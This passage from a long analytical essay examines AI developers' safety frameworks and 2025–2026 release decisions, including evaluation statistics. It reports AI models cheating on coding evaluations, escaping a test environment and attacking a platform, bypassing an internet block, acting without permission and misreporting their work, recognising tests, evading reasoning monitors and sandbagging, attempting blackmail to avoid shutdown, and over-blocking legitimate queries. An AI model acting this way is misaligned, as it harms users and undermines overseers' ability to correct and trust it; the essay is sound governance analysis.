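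The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with third parties only if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". That commitment is therefore closer than the campaign suggests to the newer text, under which OpenAI "may" seek outside input. The missing rule on halting development is a more serious problem.

### Correction or retreat

Companies have a good reason to keep the power to revise their policies. They wrote the first ones for models that did not yet exist, and some of the rules turned out to measure the wrong thing. OpenAI said it removed the "low" and "medium" risk levels in 2025 because they had played no part in how it ran the process. Revision can also strengthen a policy. The same version added written reports on capabilities and safeguards, partly modelled on Anthropic's. The SaferAI researchers accept that low scores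 may be natural in such a young field. If all changes were forbidden, a company would have to follow rules that its own experts knew were wrong.

Outsiders have difficulty telling whether a company changed a commitment to correct it or to back away from it. The researchers found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and they recommend logs that list each change with its reason. The timing of a change is also evidence. xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded the thresholds in the draft, and in August it removed the thresholds from the final version. The draft was not yet a commitment, and xAI may have had technical reasons for the change, but a company trying to avoid the consequences of failing its own test would have made the same edit.

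### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust the safeguards it requires in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

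The clause assumes that safeguards are less useful when the same help is freely available elsewhere. If a novice can learn to grow a pathogen from a model anyone can download, blocking the same instruction in ChatGPT may prevent few attacks while still frustrating legitimate researchers. The argument is weaker when the rival's model is expensive, hard to obtain or less capable, because a second source would then give more people access to dangerous help.

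Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 for how protective they are, and a careless rival releases a comparable model with safeguards that score 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. Other companies with the same clause could also drop to 4, but not to 3. The clause therefore limits how far these companies can weaken their safeguards, but the least careful company determines that limit. The SaferAI researchers similarly warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time.

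The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent such a fall, but OpenAI decides whether the condition holds. Outsiders could most easily check whether OpenAI had announced the change, but rivals can affect a decision without any announcement. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and what the public knows about those companies' safeguards. A rival's carelessness could therefore make the group more willing to accept a set of safeguards, even if the formal requirement stayed the same. The framework does not require OpenAI to disclose how much this evidence influenced the result.

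### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its earlier policies, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The case for this change is that a company that pauses alone may let less careful firms take the lead. If Anthropic paused for a year and a less cautious rival released an equally dangerous model during that time, the public would be in about as much danger, and Anthropic would have less influence over safety practice elsewhere. An unconditional promise to pause may also lack credibility, because everyone can foresee that the company will want to abandon it. On this view, the company should instead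 make a conditional promise that it intends to keep.

This argument holds only if a competitor is close behind, is less careful, and would keep going if Anthropic stopped. If several leading companies would pause together, a promise to stop when the others stop would serve the public better than permission to continue whenever the race is close. A company that judges these conditions for itself can also find a reason to continue in almost any year.

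The condition also changes when the pledge applies. A company far ahead of its rivals loses relatively little by pausing. In a close race it loses more, and commercial pressure on the safety review is likely to be strongest. The revised pledge therefore no longer applies when an outsider would most want a binding rule. Anthropic may still be right about the consequences of stopping alone, but a reader of the policy can no longer assume that development will stop if safeguards are inadequate.

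The change also shows how easily a company can revise its policy. Anthropic had presented the pledge as a central commitment, and replaced it by publishing a new version of the policy. By late 2026 the policy had gone from version 3.0 to 3.4. Frequent revision may show that a company is paying attention, but it also means that anyone checking a release against the policy must first find out which version applied at the time.

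### OpenAI's unfinished rule for Critical models

OpenAI's 2025 framework did not specify the safeguards that a model at Critical, its highest capability level, would need. OpenAI committed to halt further development of such a model until it had specified them, and said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

Events overtook that plan in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In early August, OpenAI warned that Astra might be such a model. It then paused some training and evaluation, and on 18 August it announced the rewrite of the framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it designated Astra as Critical under the existing framework, which still contained no safeguards for that level.

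Not For Private Gain concludes that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards when it needed them. These included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection for the model's weights and more monitoring. The campaign also points out that OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year. By September it was 17 months old and still did not mention the committee's power to halt a release.

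OpenAI can reply that it did not break the rule. The framework requires the company to specify safeguards, but not to do so in the framework itself, and OpenAI "expected" to make the update but did not promise to. The threshold also had drawbacks. Constantin reported that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, acknowledged in Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* that the protections might sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

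Both accounts can be true. The Critical threshold made OpenAI slow down and add protection, so it had more effect than a record or a justification would have. But OpenAI decided what protection was enough after it knew which model had to pass, while it was planning that model's release. A standard written in 2025 might have been too strict or aimed at the wrong danger, but nobody could have tailored it to Astra.

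No finished replacement for the framework seems to have appeared by late November 2026. On 28 September OpenAI wrote that it was working on a framework to codify its new practices for safety documentation during training. It had already started to require more evidence of its models' behaviour, so its practice had again changed before the written rule did.

### Who does the Preparedness team's work

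A company can also weaken a rule without editing it, by changing who gathers the evidence. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team tested for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

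The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because the Financial Times also reported that senior staff within existing teams were now responsible for separate risks, and OpenAI did not dispute this. They disagree over whether this arrangement still counts as a team. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) describes the change as part of a wider "streamlining process" before the company's planned public share sale. Business Standard says Jain and Glaese oversee safety, but OpenAI's published reply did not name the three research leaders.

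Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since February, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. The team had changed leaders before. Aleksander Mądry set it up in 2023, and OpenAI reassigned him the following year (Palazzolo, *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*). Joaquin Quiñonero Candela then took over and later stepped down to return to technical work, according to the newsletter Obsolete.

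The Next Web gives two reasons for spreading the work out. Warnings can pile up in a central team without anyone acting on them, and specialists who sit beside the engineers may notice problems earlier. OpenAI slowed Astra in August, after the reported change, so the new arrangement did not prevent the company from acting on a dangerous result.

The case against is that nobody below the head of safety may now see all the risks together. According to OpenAI's own framework, a model with strong cyber abilities that can also act independently for long periods might get past the company's monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose track of every other risk. A cyber specialist and a self-improvement specialist could each judge their part of such a model acceptable. The Safety Advisory Group is still formally responsible for combining their findings, but it depends on the reports that reach it, and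 some of the people who now prepare those reports work in the teams building the product.

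## What the evidence behind an assessment can and cannot show

Staff must turn test results into findings for the reports that the Safety Advisory Group sees. They choose tasks meant to represent a dangerous ability, run the model on them, and compare its scores with a preset mark or with human experts' scores. They then judge what the comparison implies about the threshold. Ziosi and colleagues warn that developers have little guidance on how to judge risk from test results.

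### Ruling a danger in, ruling it out, or neither

Staff can rule a dangerous ability in by showing that a model has it, or rule it out by showing that the model lacks it. Often they can do neither, and report that they "cannot rule out" the ability.

One convincing demonstration, such as breaking into a well-defended test system, is enough to show that a model has an ability. Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder, because the claim covers every prompt, tool and user that the staff did not try. In biology, the evidence for either conclusion comes from proxies.

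A company's rule for safeguards determines who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive. If the rule requires stronger safeguards only once staff have shown that a model poses a danger, a model with inconclusive results is released without them, and anyone who wants a delay has to prove the danger. If the rule requires those safeguards until staff have ruled the danger out, the burden falls on whoever wants to release the model without them.

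OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards for models that have reached a threshold, but OpenAI has also acted when it was unsure whether a model had reached one, as it did with Astra in August 2026. Google's early warning levels call for a response before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic has acted on similar uncertainty at one threshold for more than a year. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with weapons, so it released the model under ASL-3, a stricter set of protections in its policy at the time. Anthropic has concluded, however, that its models do not reach its higher biological threshold.

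### What a clean run of trials proves

Suppose that testers ask a model 60 times to complete a dangerous task and it fails every time. Let p be its true chance of success on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

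A model with a success rate just under that bound would succeed more than 480 times in 10,000 attempts. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound, so a company would need about 30,000 trials with no successes to lower the bound to one in 10,000. It could run that many automated tests, but not that many laboratory trials with human participants.

Real trials are rarely independent. The 60 attempts might be ten attempts at each of six tasks. If the ten attempts at a task always succeed or fail together, the testers have only six independent trials, and the upper bound rises to 39%. Models do repeat themselves. Experts and generalists who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) found that it converged on the same design however they prompted it.

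The trials are rarely representative either. An attacker looks for prompts that work, shares them and tries again. With a 1% chance of success per independent attempt, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Many tests also stop after a single question. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes an example from a paper that Anthropic published in November 2026. A user planning a romance scam pretends to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner, and gets advice for the scam by asking several harmless-looking questions. A test of sixty single questions includes no such conversation, so the 4.9% bound does not cover this kind of misuse.

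### Why a test can miss an ability

Testers may fail to draw out what a model can do, which is known as under-elicitation. Ziosi and colleagues list the usual causes as less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will have. In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, the model had to predict how well RNA sequences would perform an unknown function and then design better ones. It first had two hours of tool use and no examples. It then had 24 hours, a larger text budget and eight scored reports from an earlier model's attempts, and it improved on every measure. An assessment based on the two-hour scores alone would have understated what a patient user could do with the model.

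Tests can also be too easy. Once every new model gets nearly full marks, the test is saturated and can't distinguish a slightly better model from a much better one. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reports that the model solved roughly 100% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, given 30 tries at each. It also quotes Anthropic acknowledging that existing benchmarks could no longer track progress in cyber abilities. Low scores on Cybench once helped to rule out a danger. Opus 4.6's score can't do that, but it also doesn't establish that the model could attack a real company.

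A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, for example by refusing requests it would otherwise grant or by hiding an ability. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it saw the model reason about its evaluation environment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested "may be more prevalent than we believe". One response is to make tests harder to tell from ordinary work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes adding longer tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, and acknowledges that the company's testing still has limits.

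Good test results are ambiguous when a model can recognise that it is being tested. METR (2026) was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI had caught and reported the behaviour and so would probably have caught something worse. But METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A test from outside the company cannot show whether such models behave better or are better at hiding misbehaviour.

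### Whether test scores predict harm

A proxy test is useful only if success on it predicts success at the real task. One of Anthropic's biological tests asks a model to design DNA fragments that get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. Its automatic grader may pass designs that would not produce a working virus and reject some that would, and Anthropic plans to drop the test.

A randomised laboratory trial reported in February 2026 measured something closer to the feared outcome. It compared novices with and without help from mid-2025 AI models. Anthropic had been unable to rule out dangerous help from models of that generation. Of the 153 participants, 5.2% of those with AI help completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

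The result suggests that high scores on virology questions overstate how much a model helps a beginner in the lab. The red-teaming of Mythos 5.1 may explain why. That model made scaling errors and gave yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge its advice tended to catch such errors, while others continued without correcting them.

The trial does not rule out such help, however. If the two groups were nearly equal in size, the percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the 95% interval for the effect of AI help runs from about nine percentage points worse to six points better, and a six-point improvement would nearly double the completion rate. Newer models might also help more, and so might the same models if people were trained to use them.

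### How a scoring choice can decide a finding

Even after a test is complete, someone has to decide what counts as a success. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

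The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In its interim submissions on another, it included code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR tried three ways of scoring such attempts:

- Counting them as failures, its standard method, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours.
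- Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

A company that had set its limit at 40 hours would have cleared the model on the first figure and stopped it on the other two. Each method also has a fault. Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Scoring it as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a capable model.

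METR had a standard method before it saw the result, which guards against choosing the convenient number. It still did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Instead, it relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. From these it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

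METR had also cited the trend when it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, to be a low-risk improvement, but it then had a usable measurement of 2 hours 42 minutes to compare with the trend. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the measurement that might have shown a jump above the trend failed.

### From data to conclusion: Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's system card of 1 September 2026 covers one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and blocks more requests, while Claude Mythos 5.1 goes to vetted users. The card applies two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. CB-1 concerns giving novices help with known weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

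| Threshold | Test | Mark set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| CB-1 | Virology questions with images | Experts' average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| CB-1 | DNA designs that evade screening | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| CB-2 | RNA prediction and design | 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | Above it on both |
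| CB-2 | Predicting which virus shells assemble | Score of a specialised protein model | Above it |

For CB-1, the model passed the marks on two tests and fell short on the screening test that Anthropic plans to drop. Staff then had to use their judgement, because a score above 0.80 is "notable" by Anthropic's definition but does not establish that a novice could make a weapon. Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to be fully confident either way, and treated the model as having reached CB-1. That decision changed little because earlier models already had the matching safeguards. Anthropic explains in the card that it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold when the safeguards are already in place.

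The CB-2 decision depended much more on judgement. The model passed the thresholds on both automated tests, but Anthropic regards these as early indicators that cannot settle the question, so it also studied people using the model. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model.

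However, biologists who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model gave its help a median rating of only 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for a world-leading expert. Reviewers also found that it rarely had new ideas and that it accepted weak plans, sometimes misrepresented published findings, and misjudged the level of detail that laboratory work needs.

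Anthropic's staff decided that, because of these weaknesses, the model did not qualify as CB-2. No score in the card corresponds to replacing a world-leading specialist, so they had to weigh the reviewers' complaints against the generalists' success. Their decision is defensible, because planning a crop defence is only part of a weapons team's work.

But much of the evidence for the weaknesses came from an earlier version of the model that had its refusals removed. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were worse in this version than in the released one. The company observed similar weaknesses in the released model, but acknowledged that the difference between the versions modestly reduced its confidence.

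Anthropic relied least on measurement when it assessed the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. It relied mainly on the judgment of staff who had used the model in their daily work and did not think it was close to replacing them. The company also reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its pace of progress, but it redacted many of the underlying measures from the public version of its risk report.

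In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz had already complained that the autonomy tests for an earlier Anthropic model were saturated and that the company was "going on vibes". When Mythos 5.2 followed in November, Mowshowitz (2026) accused Anthropic in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* of gaslighting its readers about this threshold. Staff who work with a model every day may notice failures that no benchmark covers, and METR's outside tests of Mythos 5.1 agreed with their conclusion. Still, readers can't check an impression the way they can check a score against a threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of that older model, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had made the right release decision through a process that was breaking down.

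Three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic assessed its next model, Claude Opus 5.5, by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the new model differed only modestly and still had several of the disqualifying weaknesses, so it did not reach CB-2 either. This reasoning is sound if the earlier judgement was right and the difference is small. Small differences accumulate over a series of models, however. Five successive gains of 10% compound to 61%, even though each model would look only modestly better than the last. Comparing each model with a fixed standard would reveal the total gain, but nobody has reduced the CB-2 standard to a score.

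### Letting uncertainty trigger safeguards

Weak evidence can still hold back a release if the rule requires protections when there is doubt about a model's safety. The company then doesn't need to prove that the model is dangerous, and poor tests lead to more protection rather than less. Anthropic took this approach with Opus 4 in 2025. It later went further on AI research, committing to write sabotage risk reports for every model more capable than Opus 4.5. These reports would meet the standard set for models that cross a certain threshold, even though Anthropic had not found that these models had crossed it. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what the models could do.

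This caution also disrupts legitimate use. Mowshowitz estimated in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, interrupted about 5% of a typical user's queries. If ten of every million queries were malicious, and a classifier caught nine of them while wrongly blocking 5% of the rest, it would block about 50,000 legitimate queries, or more than 5,000 for each malicious one it caught. The malicious share and the catch rate are invented, but the imbalance arises whenever attacks are rare.

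Mowshowitz defends Fable 5's cautious safeguards, which sent blocked queries to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. He argues that Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 without them, and users would then have had the older model for everything. Such restrictions are harder to accept for people whose whole job falls inside the blocked area. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 hands most cybersecurity tasks to Opus 4.8, and that organisations whose biological research suffers have to apply for wider access.

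A rule that requires safeguards whenever a danger can't be ruled out can also stop distinguishing between models. If no available test can rule out CB-1, every new frontier model gets the CB-1 safeguards whatever its scores, and the assessment no longer affects the decision at that level. It still matters at CB-2, where Anthropic ruled out the danger for Mythos 5.1 but restricted biological research with the model anyway. That restriction was cautious, but the CB-2 rule did not require it, so Anthropic can loosen it without changing its finding.

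False alarms create pressure to loosen safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August, while continuing to bar work such as virology and toxicology. Users notice at once when a filter blocks less of their work, but it takes another round of testing to learn whether the filter also misses more attacks. If 60 attempts to get past it all failed, the upper bound on the attack success rate would again be 4.9%.

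## What release reviews have done in practice

Between 2022 and 2026, AI companies cancelled, delayed or restricted several releases on safety grounds, and added safeguards to others. They also launched models before a review had finished or before its results were public. Most of what outsiders know about these cases comes from the companies themselves or from anonymous sources.

### A cancelled release: GPT-6.1 Astra

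OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which would handle more complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September, the company announced that it had shelved the new model because the model fell short of its standards for safety and for alignment (how far an AI system acts as people intend) (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

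The tests OpenAI described concerned the model's conduct, not a new dangerous ability. According to Mint, the model sometimes continued a project without asking the user's permission, and used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and had not done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, told The Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The newspaper did not name them, as The Free Press Journal pointed out.

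Some of these faults may have come with an improvement. Jain said the new model was less prone to "laziness", or slacking off when a task gets difficult. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to correct some addresses in a company database, and the agent finds that it lacks permission to edit them. A lazy agent would give up, but a persistent one might search the company's files for somebody else's password, make the edits and report only that it has finished. OpenAI had to choose between more persistence, which customers would have paid for, and more restraint.

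Of the publicly documented cases, this one comes closest to a working gate. OpenAI had the results before the launch, they counted against launching, and OpenAI says they changed its decision. Outsiders can't check the other conditions. OpenAI does not seem to have published a figure for the standard the model missed. The thresholds in its Preparedness Framework are based on what a model can do, but this model failed because of how it behaved. OpenAI counts good behaviour among the safeguards for a model with Critical cyber abilities, since such a model might attack a system without being asked. But readers can't tell from the framework how many unauthorised actions are too many.

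Jain's quoted remarks also do not show who made the decision. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended it, the board committee may have insisted on it, or executives may have made it without either body.

The timing suggests that the decision was unwelcome, because it became public the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company usually presents new products. But OpenAI was also under other pressure that month. A week earlier, an agent in a different training run had got around a block on internet access, and OpenAI had halted much of the work on its most capable models. Launching an agent known to exceed its instructions would have been awkward even without a safety review.

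### What replaced the cancelled model

OpenAI cancelled one version and kept its base model, the network before it is trained how to behave, for further training. On 26 October it published a safety addendum for another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra (OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)). GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). For customers, the cancellation amounted to a delay of 17 to 47 days, depending on when in October OpenAI had planned to launch the cancelled version.

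The new model had a similar fault to the one it replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". In the summary that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. An agent might say it has finished a program without mentioning that it could not run the tests. Honest reporting was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends the new model for "your hardest projects", where users are least able to notice an omission.

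OpenAI may have applied the same standard both times and reached different decisions because GPT-6.2 Astra slipped much less than GPT-6.1 Astra, or because the earlier model had taken unauthorised actions. It may also have lowered its standard between September and November. The cancelled model's scores would settle this, but OpenAI has published system cards for the models it releases, and it never released this one.

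GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at getting past monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi argues that if a model recognises tests more often, then scores equal to its predecessor's mean that OpenAI is losing ground. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the scores can't confirm it. OpenAI's own biology tests showed little change since GPT-6 Astra, while a separate evaluation by Sequitur Research found large improvements. thezvi thinks the model may have held back.

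The November review did not stop the launch, but it coincided with tighter conditions. OpenAI limited the configuration with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a small group of customers it approves separately. It also began working through four detailed scenarios to prepare for a model at the Critical level in biology. In cybersecurity, it had been writing the standard for Critical safeguards while the release of a Critical model was pending.

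### Claude Mythos Preview: access for defenders first

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had built a model too powerful to release to the public. Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities with no existing fix in common applications, according to Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026). Anthropic gave a version to selected companies to help them strengthen their defences. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, says the recipients included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, several security firms and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software.

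The restriction was meant to give defenders time to find and repair the worst flaws before attackers had a similar model. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, expected other developers to release similar models within six to 18 months, Axios reported. The plan depends on defenders repairing flaws faster than those developers catch up. It also protects large companies before small ones, which may run the same software but were not on the list.

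Critics had a precedent for doubting Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, and warned that people could use it to mass-produce propaganda. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, and The Blaze notes that later systems have far surpassed GPT-2. Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises how good it is. But the evidence for Mythos Preview was more concrete than a forecast about propaganda. Software maintainers can check whether a reported flaw exists, so outsiders could test Anthropic's claim one flaw at a time.

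The decision worked as a gate, but it was discretionary. The finding came before any general release and sharply reduced who could use the model. However, Anthropic justified the restriction by what the model had found, not by a limit it had set in advance. If Anthropic had decided that a public launch would help defenders more, outsiders could not have pointed to a rule it had broken. The restriction was also fairly brief. By June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with added safeguards.

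### GPT-6 Astra: a delay and a staged release

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026 is the best-documented case of a capability threshold slowing a release. OpenAI warned on 7 August that the model might have Critical cyber abilities, then ran more tests.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The result was hard to interpret because the answers might have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. These flaws had become public only between June and August. Astra did far better on the new version than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and discovered two unreported flaws while doing it. In tests led by experts, Astra took over a computer through a well-protected browser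 when the browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

On 1 September OpenAI designated the model Critical and announced in the same post that the safeguards were already good enough for release. It said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release "over the past several weeks", but did not give the original launch date, so outsiders can't verify the length of the delay. OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks because of the attack on Hugging Face in July, and outsiders can't distinguish the delay caused by that pause from the delay caused by the Critical threshold.

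The added safeguards had a measurable effect in OpenAI's tests. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. But attackers can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore relies on further layers, including classifiers and extra monitoring of accounts it considers risky. It also initially offered advanced cybersecurity work only to a small group of testers.

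OpenAI was also worried that Astra might attack something on its own initiative. To test this, it took the hardest problems from the evaluation in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face and added honeypots, traps that let a model cheat by breaking into nearby systems. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

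Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, were less reassuring. According to Mint, the institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. The attacks were simulated, and the testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers. A model may avoid one kind of forbidden shortcut and take another, so both sets of results can be correct, but "most aligned" then describes only how a model did on particular tests.

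OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on alignment tests by the institute and by Apollo Research, a firm that studies deception by AI models. OpenAI therefore had outside evidence when it launched the model. The supply-chain findings became public 25 days later, on 28 September.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed a serious weakness on launch day. Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. When testers told the model to evade detection, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI released it with monitoring as a second line of defence. The company argued that the model had evaded the monitors largely because testers told it to, and that it broke fewer restrictions in ordinary tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside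 the company, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

That argument may be right, but OpenAI's staff still found something adverse, and the company decided that other results outweighed it. Readers can see both the finding and the company's reply, which is more than they can see in most cases, but not whether anyone in the Safety Advisory Group disagreed.

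The public evidence also changed after the release. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected some health scores because of a faulty test set-up and added results from updated alignment tests, according to the system card's change log (OpenAI, 2026). Neither change affected the launch decision. But when a company logs its corrections, others can later check what it believed on the day it decided.

### Meta's delay of a Muse model

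There is much less evidence about Meta's case. In September 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. The delay served as an example of a company managing its own risks, so he had a reason to stress the safety motive. Without the original release date, the adverse finding and the name of whoever ruled on it, an outsider can't tell whether a risk review held the model back or it was late for another reason.

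### Claude Opus 4: released with stronger protection

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under its ASL-3 protections because the company could not rule out that the model could give dangerous help with weapons. The protections included classifiers to block such help and better security against theft of the model's weights. Holod's *СМИ* (2025), relying on a report by Axios, noted that Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic had placed at the third of its four levels.

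The assessment probably affected the release more in the preceding months than on the day itself. Anthropic had published research on its classifiers at the start of 2025, so it could add them without first having to invent them. Its engineers may have prepared early because they expected a strict rule, or the company may always have planned to add classifiers.

On 14 May Anthropic introduced version 2.2 of its policy, eight days before it launched the first model that had to meet the ASL-3 security standard. The new version reduced the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing the weights. There may have been good technical reasons for this, because few companies can defend themselves against a skilled employee who already has access, but it made the standard easier to meet.

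Testing of Opus 4 also produced a widely reported finding that did not stop the release. In one experiment, Anthropic gave the model fake emails indicating that it would soon be shut down and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail him several times. The ASL-3 decision concerned weapons, so no threshold applied to this result.

The system card for Opus 4 includes a rarer finding, a recommendation against release. Apollo Research tested an early version and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic responded that it had since fixed part of the cause and that, in its own tests, later versions behaved much more like other frontier models. Anthropic did not simply overrule the advice, since it did not release the version Apollo had rejected, but Anthropic rather than Apollo judged that the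 problem was solved.

### Launches that outran the review

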